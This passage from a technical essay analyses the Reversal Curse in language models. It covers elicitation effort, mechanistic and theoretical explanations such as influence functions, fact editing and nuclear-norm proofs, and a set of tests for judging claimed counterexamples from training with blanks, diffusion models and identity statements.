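Researchers who test AI systems for dangerous capabilities have a similar problem. They use "elicitation" to mean getting a model to perform as well as it can, for example with better prompts, extra tools or fine-tuning. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about what a model can do is really about one testing configuration if it doesn't describe the elicitation. It cites results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which elicitation mattered far more on some tasks than switching to another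 version of the model.

Nobody has established how much effort is enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says there is no clear boundary, because there will always be another way to improve a model's score. It suggests putting in more effort than a malicious user probably would, but says this is likely to be excessive and leaves the right amount as an open question.

The Reversal Curse does not involve a malicious user whose effort researchers would have to exceed. A reasonable substitute would be to put at least as much effort into the reverse direction as into the forward one. Allen-Zhu and Li did something similar. They added mixed training to the reversal test because they were presenting a negative result, tried two different proportions of questions, and reported the better score. Choosing the best score makes a negative finding more cautious, although it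 would exaggerate a positive one.

The researchers' motives affect how likely each attempt is to succeed. Someone who wants a negative result can try ten setups half-heartedly and stop. In the Bayesian example, reducing each attempt's chance of success from 20% to 5% raises the probability that a working setup exists after the failed attempts from 4% to 20%. Berglund and colleagues wanted a negative result by the time they wrote their paper, although two of them had first come across the failure while working on something else.

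A failure is stronger evidence when the researchers hoped the method that failed would work. Golovneva and colleagues wanted to cure the Reversal Curse, and they found that standard fine-tuning scored 0% on reversing name-first facts with every pretrained model they tried. But standard fine-tuning was the baseline their own method had to beat, so they had little reason to look for settings that would improve it. Lin and colleagues provide a better example. They tried two remedies, mixed training and fine-tuning on questions and answers, and reported that both left their models close to chance on questions unlike those in training. Failed remedies are harder to publish than successful ones, so there have probably been more of them than the literature shows.

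Before starting a search, researchers should write down which setups they will try, how long each run will last and what score would count as success. They should then report every run, because leaving out one that partly succeeded could greatly affect the Bayesian calculation. If they report every run, their reason for stopping has little effect on the calculation, since the failures are the same whether they ran out of money or lost patience.

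A long search will also produce some successes by luck. In Experiment 3, for example, accuracy reached 7% at the best point of the best run, and someone could have presented this as the beginning of reversal. Repeating that run's setup with new facts and new random seeds would show whether the result was luck.

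## Evidence from inside the model and from proofs

A failed search provides little evidence about setups that differ in some important way from those researchers tried. Knowing the mechanism behind the failure can help more. If a particular feature of training causes the failure, researchers can expect the same result in untested setups that share the feature. They can also work out what would have to change for a model to succeed.

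### What one training step changes

When a model trains on the sentence "A is B" by next-token prediction, its loss includes terms for predicting A at the start of the sentence and B after "A is", but no term for predicting A after B.

Berglund and colleagues base a brief, tentative explanation on this. Training on "A is B" may change the model's internal representation of A so that it contains information about B. Changing the representation of B to match would make sense, but the update is "myopic". It depends on how well the model predicts B from A, not on whether it will ever have to predict A from B.

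This doesn't yet show that the reverse answer stays unlikely, because an update can have side effects. For a small step with learning rate η, the change in the reverse log-probability is approximately

Δ log P(A | B) ≈ η ∇log P(A | B) · ∇log P(B | A),

where ∇ stands for the list of slopes with respect to every weight in the model. If the two predictions use separate weights, the product is zero and the reverse answer doesn't change. If they share weights in a helpful way, it is positive, and the model gets better at the reverse question although nothing in the loss asked for it. The negative claim needs this product to be no larger, on average, for the right source than for a wrong one.

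Berglund and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their explanation does not rule out a model that has learned to store A and B symmetrically. Whether real models share weights in this way is an empirical question that researchers can investigate without asking a model any reverse questions.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if one more example were added to its training data. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to pretrained models with up to 52 billion parameters. For a chosen prompt and completion, they estimated how much each candidate training example would raise the completion's log-probability.

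Retraining a large model for each candidate would cost far too much, so the method uses calculus instead. It gives the new example a tiny weight in the training loss and calculates how the best-fitting weights of the model would shift. The resulting formula is

influence = ∇log P(completion | prompt)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇log P(example).

This is the product from the previous formula with a correction, H⁻¹, in the middle. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the total training loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the effect of changes that would make the model worse on the rest of its training data.

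#### Reversed examples

The researchers first noticed the effect of word order in real training text. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was" and the completion "George Washington", the most influential passages consistently had a phrase like "first President of the United States" before the name.

They then wrote examples about invented things, so that the model would have to learn a new association. One query was "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was", with the completion "Zorald Pfaff". Reworded examples kept a high influence as long as they had the same meaning and the name came last. The influence fell to nearly zero when the researchers removed the name, and fell substantially when they put it first.

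Some influence remained in the reversed examples, but it didn't change when the researchers deleted the phrase about the presidency, so it seems to have come from the name itself becoming more likely in general. This control is similar to comparing the likelihood of the correct name after matching and shuffled descriptions, and it gives the same result. A second query, about an invented substance made of two others, showed the same pattern.

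Order also mattered in translation from English into Mandarin. Grosse and colleagues report that swapping the two languages in the most influential examples reduced their influence by at least a factor of ten. In the one example they print in full, influence fell about fourfold, from 0.116 to 0.030. However, a version containing only the Mandarin text scored 0.020, and subtracting that baseline from both scores leaves 0.096 and 0.010, close to a tenfold difference.

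These results add to Experiment 1, which tested only fine-tuning, because they concern the weights that models acquired in pretraining.

#### What the approximations leave out

The exact Hessian of a model with 52 billion parameters is too large to compute. The formula also assumes that training has reached a single best solution, which doesn't happen with large models. Grosse and colleagues therefore replaced the Hessian with a simpler matrix that treats each layer separately. Their estimates were about as accurate as those from a slower standard method, but they measured accuracy against a modified target, which assumes that the model stays close to its final weights. They did not test how well that target matches the effect of real training.

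The influence calculations also covered only the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token's representation separately and contain most of the model's weights. The attention layers, which move information between tokens, were held fixed, so a reverse link that formed through changes in attention would not show up in the results.

Influence functions estimate the effect of a very small change near the end of training, which is their most important limitation as evidence for a negative claim. Wang and colleagues' models learned to join facts only after long training on many examples, and the effect of a single example near the final weights might not reveal such a process. Grosse and colleagues accept that models could still learn to generalise across word orders through nonlinear processes that influence functions miss.

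#### A possible reason for the effect

Grosse and colleagues suggest that the two orders use different layers. A model processes the words it has read from the bottom layers upwards and works out the details of the next word in the top layers. With "The first President of the United States was George Washington", the model represents the description in its lower layers and produces the name from its upper ones. With the reversed sentence, it represents the name in the lower layers and produces the description from the upper ones. Changing what the lower layers represent about Washington doesn't directly change what the upper layers predict about him.

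This explanation is more specific than the argument about the loss, so we can tell more clearly where it should apply. Grosse and colleagues limit it to models whose layers don't share weights, so it gives no reason to expect failure in models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly, such as those Kohli and colleagues tested on two-hop questions.

### Editing a stored fact

If a model stored "A is B" as a symmetrical link, changing the fact in one direction should also change it in the other. Meng and colleagues developed a method that edits facts by calculating a change to the weights, without further training. Berglund and colleagues say these edits work in only one direction, which suggests that models may store the two directions separately.

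The method treats an MLP layer as a memory that takes a key and returns a value. If W is the layer's weight matrix, the key for A is the vector k_A, and the value that leads the model to say B is v_B, a simplified version of the edit is

W′ = W + (v_B − W k_A) k_Aᵀ / (k_Aᵀ k_A).

Multiplying W′ by k_A gives v_B, as intended. If the key for B is at right angles to the key for A, multiplying W′ by k_B gives the same result as before the edit. If the two keys overlap, the edit pushes the output for B towards v_B, which does not help the model produce A.

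The formula therefore makes the edit one-directional. The failure to reverse is evidence only that the rest of the model doesn't use the same entry to get from B to A, and a model could get there another way. The method also assumes that a fact is stored mainly in the edited layer and that the layer behaves like a simple lookup table. Berglund and colleagues reasonably call this evidence circumstantial.

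### A proof about training dynamics

Researchers can avoid these approximations by studying a model simple enough to analyse exactly with mathematics. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* studies two such models.

The simpler one reads a single token x and scores every possible next token y by the formula

score(y | x) = xᵀΘy,

where x and y are also the tokens' fixed vectors and Θ is a matrix of trainable weights. The training data contain all but one of the pairs in both orders, and the remaining pair in one order only. If each token's vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the score for y after x is one entry of Θ and the score for x after y is a different entry. Training on x followed by y raises the first entry without raising the second.

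The proof covers random vectors too, provided they have enough dimensions to be nearly at right angles to one another. It shows that, with high probability,

reverse loss now / reverse loss at start ≥ (training loss now / training loss at start)^ε,

where ε can be as small as desired if the number of dimensions is large enough. With ε = 0.01, for example, the training loss could fall by a factor of 1,000 while the reverse loss kept at least 93% of its initial value. This holds at every point in training, so training for longer would not help.

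The other model is a one-layer transformer that learns three-token sentences, each made up of an entity, an arrow for the relation and a second entity. Under assumptions that include zero initial weights and a suitable learning rate, the probability of the right answer approaches 1 in the trained direction. In the reverse direction, that probability never exceeds 1/M, where M is the vocabulary size, so the model does no better than a random guess.

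Both models lack features that might help a real language model. The first has no weights that represent a general rule about order, so it can't learn one from seeing other pairs in both directions. In the transformer, the last token is the arrow, which can't attend to itself. The arrow therefore has no effect on the prediction, and the model gives the same answer whether the question asks for the forward relation or its inverse. A proof that such models fail is weak evidence about models that can represent the rule.

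The paper's experiment with 200 pairs partly addresses this, because it used a 24-layer model based on GPT-2. The model's scores for linking each entity to its partner became large in the trained direction but stayed close to zero in the untrained direction. The same asymmetry appears in the proofs, although the experiment doesn't show that it arises for the same reason.

### A proof that the reverse margin is zero

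Ma and colleagues study a one-layer transformer that does use the relation. Its training data consist of N forward facts, such as "Alice's husband is Bob", and the reverse question is who Bob's wife is. No name appears on both sides of the facts, and each person belongs to only one couple.

The model reads an entity s and a relation r, and gives equal attention to both. Its scores for all possible answers are

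scores = ½ W z_s + ½ W z_r,

where z_s and z_r are the vectors for the entity and the relation. W is the product of two trainable matrices, W_O and W_Vᵀ. The attention is fixed, so these are the only weights that change.

The vectors are also fixed. Each entity and the forward relation, "husband", have one-hot vectors, with a single 1 in their own position and zeros elsewhere. The vector for the reverse relation, "wife", is the negative of the one for "husband". Ma and colleagues justify this by citing earlier research on word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes close to "queen".

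#### From training to a minimisation problem

Many different matrices W would answer all the training questions correctly, so the proof has to establish which one gradient descent finds. Ma and colleagues use a result by Huang and colleagues for this. If the learning rate is small enough and the loss falls below 1 at some point, the proportions between the weights approach a solution of the following problem:

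minimise ½‖W‖∗², subject to a margin of at least 1 for every training question and every wrong answer.

The margin is the score of the right answer minus the score of a wrong one. ‖W‖∗ is the nuclear norm of the matrix W, the sum of its singular values, which measure how strongly W stretches vectors in its main directions. A matrix that repeats a few patterns tends to have a smaller nuclear norm than one with many independent patterns.

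The nuclear norm appears because training adjusts two matrices whose product is W, instead of adjusting W directly. The nuclear norm ‖W‖∗ is the smallest possible value of half the sum of the squared entries of two matrices with product W. Gradient descent tends towards solutions that achieve their margins with small weights, so here it tends to produce a W with a small nuclear norm.

Huang and colleagues' result guarantees only a point that meets the usual conditions for an optimum, and that point may not be the optimum itself. Ma and colleagues also trained the model with ten pairs, and its weights matched the predicted solution.

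#### Theorem 3.3 for two couples

By Theorem 3.3, the margin between the right source and any other source on a reverse question is exactly zero when training contains at least two facts, all of them forward, and the problem has a single optimal solution.

With two couples (Alice and Bob, Carol and Dan), the problem is small enough to solve by hand from Ma and colleagues' equations. Each column below shows how much an input adds to each answer's score, omitting the factor of ½, which only affects the scale.

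| Answer | Alice | Carol | Bob | Dan | "husband" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | −1/12 | −1/12 | **0** | **0** | −1/6 |
| Carol | −1/12 | −1/12 | **0** | **0** | −1/6 |
| Bob | 7/12 | −5/12 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Dan | −5/12 | 7/12 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |

The matrix has four two-by-two blocks and a column for the relation. The lower-left block stores the forward facts, because it gives Alice's husband a higher score than Carol's. The model would have to store the reverse facts in the upper-right block, shown in bold.

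For the forward question "Alice's husband is", the model computes the scores by adding the columns for Alice and "husband". Bob scores 7/12 + 1/6 = 3/4 and everyone else scores −1/4, so the model correctly outputs Bob, with a margin of 1.

For "Bob's wife is", the model subtracts the column for "husband" from the column for Bob. Alice and Carol both get 1/6, and Bob and Dan both get −1/6, so the model ranks the two wives above the two husbands but ranks Alice and Carol equally.

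Training never gives the model Bob or Dan as an input, so their columns don't affect the training margins. Setting a column to zero can't increase the nuclear norm, so if there is only one optimal solution, its columns for Bob and Dan must be zero. The same argument works for any number of couples.

A finite training run will not produce an exact zero, because the columns for Bob and Dan still depend on the model's random starting weights. But those weights contain no information about who is married to whom, so they are as likely to favour Carol as Alice.

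The margin between two answers is also the difference between their log-probabilities. Theorem 3.3 therefore predicts that the difference d in Berglund and colleagues' log-probability test is zero, and the test detected no difference. This result only weakly supports the theorem's mechanism, because any explanation in which training creates no reverse link predicts the same result.

### Theorem 3.4 and identity statements

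Ma and colleagues then add statements that map each person to themselves, such as "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob", and call this addition the identity bridge. The statements contain no information about who is married to whom, and none of them has Bob before Alice. The relation "name" has a vector of zeros because the vectors for "husband" and "wife" cancel out.

By Theorem 3.4, the same model, trained in the same way on the forward facts and the identity statements, now has a positive margin on every reverse question. The theorem again assumes at least two facts and a single optimal solution. Solving the equations for the two couples gives this matrix, rounded to two decimal places:

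| Answer | Alice | Carol | Bob | Dan | "husband" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 0 | **−0.14** | **−0.58** | −1 |
| Carol | 0 | 1 | **−0.58** | **−0.14** | −1 |
| Bob | 0 | −1 | 0.86 | −0.14 | 1 |
| Dan | −1 | 0 | −0.14 | 0.86 | 1 |

For "Bob's wife is", subtracting the last column from Bob's now gives Alice 0.86, Carol 0.42, Bob −0.14 and Dan −1.14. Alice, the right answer, leads by 0.44. As training continues, the weights grow and this margin widens, so the model gives Alice a higher probability.

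#### Why the missing facts appear

To see where the reverse margin comes from, it helps to look only at how the model tells the two couples apart. For each kind of input and each kind of answer, take the score of the person from the same couple and subtract the score of the person from the other couple. This leaves four numbers:

| | Input is a wife | Input is a husband |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is a wife | f | g |
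| Answer is a husband | l | m |

The reverse margin is g. Forward facts alone require only that l be at least 1, and minimising the nuclear norm then sets f, g and m to zero.

The identity statements also require f and m to be at least 1. With three ones in the table, its nuclear norm is √(4 + (1 − g)²), which is smallest when g is also 1. All four entries then repeat a single pattern, which pairs the members of each couple. The model also has to distinguish wives from husbands, which affects the rest of the matrix and reduces the best value of g from 1 to 0.44.

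Ma and colleagues prove that the task is equivalent to out-of-context reasoning about two descriptions of the same person. The model learns that the name of "Alice's husband" is Bob and that the wife of "Alice's husband" is Alice. It also learns that Bob's name is Bob. Because "Alice's husband" and "Bob" share a name, the model extends the fact about the wife from "Alice's husband" to "Bob".

The result depends on training two matrices instead of one. If gradient descent adjusted W directly, starting from zero, the statement about Bob's name would lower the scores for Alice and Carol in Bob's column equally, so the reverse margin would stay at zero even with the identity statements. Both versions of the model can represent the same matrices, so the difference comes only from which matrix training produces.

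### How far the proofs extend

Within its assumptions, a theorem covers cases that no experiment could exhaust. Theorem 3.3 applies to any number of forward facts from two upwards, and to any width of the two trained matrices above a minimum. Training more one-layer models of this kind would add nothing to it. But real language models violate most of the assumptions that Ma and colleagues make:

| Assumption | Real language models |
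|---|---|
| One attention layer and no MLP layers | Many layers of both kinds |
| Fixed, equal attention to the entity and the relation | Attention that changes in training and varies with the text |
| A separate one-hot vector for each entity | Names and descriptions with several tokens, whose vectors overlap |
| A reverse relation that is exactly the negative of the forward one | At best an approximate relationship, learned from text |
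| Forward facts in which the target is never an input | Descriptions whose tokens the model reads while predicting later ones |
| Very small training steps, continued indefinitely | A limited number of larger steps, often from pretrained weights |

Assuming one-hot vectors probably does not account for the result by itself, because the proof for the simpler model in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* needs only nearly orthogonal vectors.

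The assumption about the reverse relation matters more for success than for failure. With forward facts alone, Bob's column is zero, so the model can't distinguish between Alice and Carol even if "wife" has a new vector unrelated to "husband". With the identity statements, subtracting "husband" makes the model answer with a wife. If "wife" added nothing to the scores, Bob's own name would rank first, with 0.86.

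Theorem 3.3 depends most on its fifth assumption. In a real sentence about the director of "A Journey Through Time", the model reads "A Journey" before it predicts "Through Time", so training can change how it processes those words. A proof for real models would have to show that none of these changes favours the director's name, which the argument about unused columns can't do.

The two theorems also bear on different scopes of the negative claim. Theorem 3.3 supports scope 2, in which models train on forward facts alone, by showing in a simple case why the reverse link doesn't form. Theorem 3.4 counts against scope 4, which covers any autoregressive model and any training data that leaves out the reverse statement. A one-layer transformer is very small, but a claim about all autoregressive models must hold for it too. Ma and colleagues' partial success with a pretrained model suggests that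 the effect isn't limited to the simple case.

Theorem 3.4 also shows a weakness in the original argument about the loss. Even with the identity statements, no term in the loss requires the model to predict Alice from Bob, yet the model learns to do it. The missing term can explain why a model isn't directly trained to reverse a fact, but to predict that the model will fail, we must also show that nothing else in the training data links the two directions.

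## What counts as a counterexample

Since 2023, researchers have found several ways to get language models to answer reversed questions, some with scores close to 100%. A success refutes the claim that a model does not generalise to the reverse direction only if the model generalised from the forward direction. In most of these cases, the training taught the model the reverse direction in a less obvious form.

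### Six tests

A counterexample to the Reversal Curse should pass these tests:

1. The training data do not contain the reverse of a tested fact in any wording, language or word order.
2. Training never requires the model to predict the source from the target.
3. The test prompt does not contain the answer.
4. The right answer beats wrong answers from the same dataset, on facts whose reverse the model has never seen.
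5. The model cannot reach the answer by a shortcut, such as earlier knowledge or copying.
6. Other researchers can reproduce the result with new facts and other models.

A result does not refute any version of the claim if the answer was in the prompt, or if guessing or a shortcut would have scored as well, because the model may not have reversed anything. If the training included the reverse fact, or practice in predicting the source from the target, the result shows only that models can learn a direction they are trained on, which is not in dispute.

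When a result passes all six tests, the scope it refutes depends on what the researchers had to change:

- If ordinary next-token training on forward facts was enough, in a model of the usual size, scope 2 fails, and scopes 3 and 4 fail with it.
- If the same training works only in a model larger than anyone has tried so far, scopes 3 and 4 fail.
- If the model needed extra text about the people in the tested facts, only scope 4 fails.
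- If the model needed a training method that isn't autoregressive, all four scopes survive, because none of them covers such methods.

Scope 1 would fail only if someone repeated the original experiment and found reversal.

### Multiple-choice questions

Lin and colleagues' results look like a counterexample on multiple-choice questions but not on open ones. They fine-tuned six models from the Llama, Vicuna and Mistral families on name-first facts. The models then picked the right name from four options 64.8% to 78.3% of the time, but scored between 0.3% and 3.9% on open questions about the same facts, even though the scoring gave credit for partly matching words.

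A model can do well on this test without reversing anything. It can take each name in the list, recall the description in the trained order, and check it against the question. Lin and colleagues found evidence of this strategy when they asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before answering. Although the question gave a description, 82% to 97% of the recalled facts started with a name.

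The same strategy explains why the models failed with description-first facts, for which going from name to description is the untrained direction. The models named the right person in 84.6% to 94.2% of open questions, but in only 22.3% to 31.4% of multiple-choice questions. One model wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed "Abyssal Melodies" and chose him over Uriah Hawthorne, the correct answer.

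The name-first result fails the third test because the answer is in the prompt, but it does show that a model can use a forward fact to answer a reverse question when it has a few candidates to check. The description-first result is another example of the Reversal Curse, in a format that should have made the question easier.

### Reversed text

Golovneva and colleagues trained models on each document both as written and in reverse. In one version they reversed the word order but kept names intact, which turns the sentence about Daphne Barrington into roughly "'A Journey Through Time' of director the is Daphne Barrington". In another they cut the text into random segments of up to 25 tokens and reversed the order of the segments.

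Both versions worked for name-first facts. A Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.0% in reverse after standard fine-tuning, 89.7% with names kept intact, and 99.0% with random segments. For description-first facts, where the model has to produce a whole description, only random segments helped much, raising the score from 4.0% to 70.0%.

These results fail the first two tests. The reversed sentence has the film before the director, so training teaches the model to predict her name from the title. The model must transfer what it learned from scrambled English to ordinary English, but the title comes before her name in both.

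Golovneva and colleagues also repeated Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with invented biographies, and the result suggests that the model learned only the predictions it was trained to make on the reversed text. When the reversal kept names intact, accuracy at recovering a full name from all six attributes rose from zero to 99.0%. Given only the date of birth, the model still scored 0.0%, which shared birthdays alone would not explain. In the reversed biographies the name came after all the other details, so the model had learned to predict it from all of them together.

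Their baseline supports the negative claim. In a task with invented code words, they trained standard models on every forward pair and half of the reverse pairs. The models scored 0% on the other half.

Lampinen and colleagues used the ability of models to reverse facts in context. They had a model draw inferences from its training documents while those documents were in its prompt, then added the inferences to the fine-tuning data. This improves reversal without anyone writing the reversed facts by hand, so it is a reasonable solution to the practical problem. But it puts the reversed statements in the training data, so it also fails the first test.

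### Filling in blanks

Other methods keep the facts in their original order but hide parts of each sentence for the model to fill in. When the name is hidden, the model has to predict it from the description.

Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, compared training on blanks with next-token prediction, using Berglund and colleagues' name-first facts. They used GLM, a family of models that can be trained either way. To train Llama models on blanks, they developed a method, BICO, that hides 15% of the tokens and temporarily lets the model use the text on both sides of each blank. Half of the BICO training steps still used next-token prediction.

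| Model | Reverse accuracy, next-token prediction | Reverse accuracy, filling in blanks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-2B | 0% | 88% |
| GLM-10B | 0% | 74% |
| Llama-7B | 0% | 68% |
| Llama-13B | 0% | 72% |

The comparison is clean because each row uses the same model and the same facts. The comparison fails the second test, so it is not a counterexample, but it helps locate the problem. During the test, the Llama models read from left to right as usual. A left-to-right model can therefore store and retrieve the answer to a reverse question, but ordinary training does not lead it to store that answer.

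With description-first facts, BICO made the right description more probable but hardly changed exact-match accuracy.

#### Masked diffusion models

A masked diffusion model learns to restore randomly hidden tokens, and generates text by filling in blanks over several rounds. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* points out that learning to fill in blanks does not fully explain why these models can reverse facts. Training on "A is B" with A hidden teaches the model to predict A when the blank is to the left of B, but in the reverse question "B is …" the blank is to the right of B.

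The order of the names in the text determines which name an autoregressive model predicts from the other, but this is not true of diffusion models. Their training includes predicting the source from the target, so they fail the second test, but they also generalise from one word order to another.

The paper explains this with a one-layer model, in which B adds

α × Y(A, B)

to the score of A. Y(A, B) is a stored number for how strongly B suggests A, and it is the same wherever B appears. The attention weight α does depend on position, and it determines how much of that stored evidence reaches the blank. Training with A hidden raises Y(A, B), and the reverse question uses the same number.

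For the weights that store what B suggests, the product of the forward and reverse slopes is

∇L_forward · ∇L_reverse = α_f α_r (p_f − e_A) · (p_r − e_A),

where p_f and p_r are the model's probabilities for every token in the two cases, and e_A has a 1 for A and zeros elsewhere. Both brackets are negative for A and positive for every other token, so the product is always positive. A small step that improves the forward prediction through these weights therefore improves the reverse one too. Next-token prediction on "A is B" leaves Y(A, B) unchanged.

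In an experiment with pairs of letters in a fixed order, one-layer diffusion models scored between 33.9% and 55.7% in the untrained order, depending on the length of the sequence. Comparable autoregressive models scored 0%, although they had learned the trained order almost perfectly. The score in the untrained order also depended on how a model represented position. For sequences of 10 tokens, it was 11.5% when position affected the stored evidence, 43.1% with the standard method of representing relative position, and 99.8% with a simpler method called ALiBi.

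### A second entry

Coda-Forno and colleagues tested whether these methods work because the model practises predicting the source. They adapted Gemma 3 4B without changing how it reads. Each training example was a sentence with some parts blanked out, followed by the complete sentence. They trained the model on next-token prediction and computed the loss only on the complete sentence. They also tested BERT-Large, an older model with 340 million parameters that reads in both directions and learns by filling in blanks.

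On the invented celebrities, ordinary training left Gemma near 0% in reverse, while training with blanks brought it to 45.0%. BERT reached 86.4%. The models differ in size and in how they process text, so we can't tell from this gap which objective is better.

| Dataset | Two-way reading with blanks | Left-to-right reading with blanks | Source never blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract entities, small models trained from scratch | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
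| Comparisons between nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

For the last column, the researchers still blanked out the relation and the target, but never the source. Reverse accuracy fell to zero on all three datasets.

Gemma's result shows why the second test is necessary. The training text includes examples like "(blank) is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'. Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", which train the model to produce her name after reading the title. But the text contains no reverse statement, so the result would refute scope 4 if scope 4 were read literally.

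The order of the names isn't enough. Some examples in the last column also had the target before the source, such as "Daphne Barrington (blank) 'A Journey Through Time'", followed by the complete sentence. Her name comes after the title there too, but the model can copy it from the first half without using the title. The "A is B. A is also C" texts that Evans described may likewise teach the reverse direction very little, although they contain both orders.

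#### Whether the model reversed the first entry

A model trained with blanks seems to recall a fact in reverse only if it has been trained to predict that fact's source from its target. This suggests that the model learns two entries for each fact, one for each direction. If the training had taught it to reverse stored facts in general, it should also be able to reverse a fact it had learned only forwards.

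Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for further evidence in the models' internal activity. For 20 facts, they compared the states that a model used to produce the missing name in each direction. The states for a fact and its reverse were far apart. In models trained like Gemma, a linear classifier could not distinguish the step between a fact and its reverse from the step between that fact and an unrelated one. In models trained like BERT, the classifier confused reversals mainly with other facts about the same source.

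Neither result rules out a shared entry. Twenty facts is a small sample, and the researchers acknowledge that a more complicated, nonlinear rule could still connect the two directions. The zeros in the last column may also arise because models like BERT cannot output anything they have never practised outputting. Such a model scored 0% even in the forward direction when the target was visible in every example but never blanked out. This is less likely to explain Gemma's zero, because Gemma still had to output each name when it reproduced the complete sentence.

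The models had learned more than a loose association between two names. After learning that "femp are more dangerous than glon", they did not complete "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp". They used the reverse link only when the wording required it.

### Apparent successes of ordinary training

Some of the same studies report reverse scores above zero after ordinary next-token training. If these scores were real, they would matter more than any of the results above, because they would refute scope 2.

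Golovneva and colleagues' 7B model scored 4.0% on description-first facts after standard fine-tuning, close to the 3.3% expected from guessing among the 30 trained descriptions. The scoring was also lenient, since it counted any answer that contained the right description in its first 64 tokens.

Another possible counterexample comes from the larger models in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*. After fine-tuning on sentences that led from a parent to a child, Llama-3.1 8B named the parent of a given child 15.9% of the time. But the dataset contains real celebrities, and pretraining already makes models better at naming a celebrity's parent than at naming that parent's child, so some of this score may come from earlier knowledge. After training in the opposite direction, the same model scored only 6.9%. Two Qwen models, including the more recent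 Qwen-3.5 4B, scored 3% or less both ways. The two diffusion models scored between 43.7% and 54.0%, though earlier knowledge may have contributed to those scores too.

The third is easy to overlook because Lv and colleagues present it as a baseline. They fine-tuned Llama-7B on 100 translations from Chinese into English, then tested it on the same pairs from English into Chinese. The model got 51% right before fine-tuning and 63% after ordinary next-token training. It already knew many of the phrases, so the gain could come from learning the format of the answers rather than from reversal. Testing it on phrases that were not in the training data would help to settle this. If accuracy on those also rose by 12 points, the gain would have nothing to do with reversing the trained pairs.

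### Identity statements

The strongest candidate is Ma and colleagues' experiment with identity statements. They took real first names, paired them at random into 100 couples, and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on three kinds of question and answer:

- "The name of Alice's husband is?" with the answer "Bob", repeated six times.
- "The wife of Alice's husband is?" with the answer "Alice".
- "The name of Bob is?" with the answer "Bob".

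The model was then asked "The wife of Bob is?" Its accuracy rose to nearly 50% over three random seeds, and a parent-and-child version of the task gave a similar result. After training on forward facts alone, accuracy stayed at zero.

This result passes more of the tests than any other. No training example mentions Bob and then asks for Alice, and the test question does not contain her name. Since the couples are random, pretraining can't help, and guessing among 100 wives would be right 1% of the time. The researchers searched six learning rates and three weight decay strengths for the best results, which may have raised accuracy a little but can't explain the gap between 1% and 50%.

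The main shortcut, copying the name in the question, can lower the reverse score but not inflate it. Copying gives the right answer to "The wife of Alice's husband is?", but a model that does this would answer "Bob" when asked for Bob's wife. Ma and colleagues found that the share of these wrong answers reached nearly 100% within a few training steps, dropped to about 10% within 200 steps, then slowly rose again.

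The researchers kept each couple's examples in the same batch instead of shuffling them. This is harmless if the model reads every example separately, but training software sometimes joins short examples into one passage, which could put Bob's name before a question whose answer is "Alice". The researchers don't mention joining examples, but anyone replicating the work should check that the software doesn't do this.

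#### Whether the added sentence trains the reverse relation

On one reading, the sentence "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" contains no information about Bob, because the same is true of any married woman, whoever her husband is. If so, the model must have found Alice by combining this sentence with the forward fact, and the experiment is a real counterexample to scope 4.

On the other reading, the sentence trains the reverse relation indirectly. "Alice's husband" is a description of Bob. If the model represents that phrase much as it represents Bob, then learning to answer "Alice" is close to learning that Bob's wife is Alice. The training text places the source after a description of the target, though never after the target's name.

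Ma and colleagues' own results favour the second reading. They also tried the plainer statement "The name of Alice is Alice", which contains no description of Bob and doesn't use the word "wife". The pretrained model never learned to reverse the facts from this statement, although it is enough in their one-layer model. The difference in wording doesn't matter in the one-layer model because they assume vectors that make "the name of Alice" and "the wife of Alice's husband" the same input.

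The one-layer model also allows a sharper test, which isn't in the paper but follows from its equations. Suppose the training data contain "The name of Alice is Carol" and "The name of Carol is Alice", while everything else stays the same. Swapping the rows for Alice and Carol in the solved matrix satisfies the new training questions by the same margins and leaves the nuclear norm unchanged, so the swapped matrix is the new solution. The model still answers that Alice's husband is Bob, but it now answers that Bob's wife is Carol, with the same lead of 0.44.

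A model that had inverted the forward fact would answer "Alice". In the one-layer model, then, the added statement supplies the answer, and the forward fact only connects Bob with "Alice's husband". The model still generalises, because nothing in the training data says who Bob's wife is, but it does so by transferring a fact from one description of a person to another rather than by inverting a stored fact.

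Someone could run the same check on the pretrained model by training it on "The wife of Alice's husband is Carol" for some of the couples. If it then named Carol as Bob's wife, the second reading would be right.

Another useful experiment would include the added sentences for only half of the couples and train the model on only forward facts for the other half. Success on the second half would be much more important than the existing result, because it would mean that the model had learned a general rule for reversing facts. That would refute scope 2.

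#### How far the result extends

The method works much less well with longer names. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the researchers replaced names with one-token numbers such as "34", about 50% with two-token names such as "Sophia", and 10% with three-token names such as "Catalina". Full names like "Daphne Barrington" are probably at least as long, so the method might not help much with the facts in Experiment 1. Accuracy also varied with weight decay, from 12% at the lowest setting to 55% at the best one.

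The published results cover one small model and two family relations. Training with blanks is better supported, because three research groups using different models and datasets have found that it helps.

Scope 4 fails as worded if Ma and colleagues' result holds up. Someone who accepts the second reading could widen scope 4's exception to cover any sentence that states the reverse relation about a description of the target. The experiment would then no longer refute scope 4, but scope 4 would be much weaker than the claim that autoregressive models have a fundamental limitation. The result doesn't affect scope 2 on either reading.

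| Candidate | What the researchers changed | Result in reverse | Scope refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Four possible answers in the question | 64.8–78.3% on name-first facts, against 25% by chance | None, because the prompt contains the answer |
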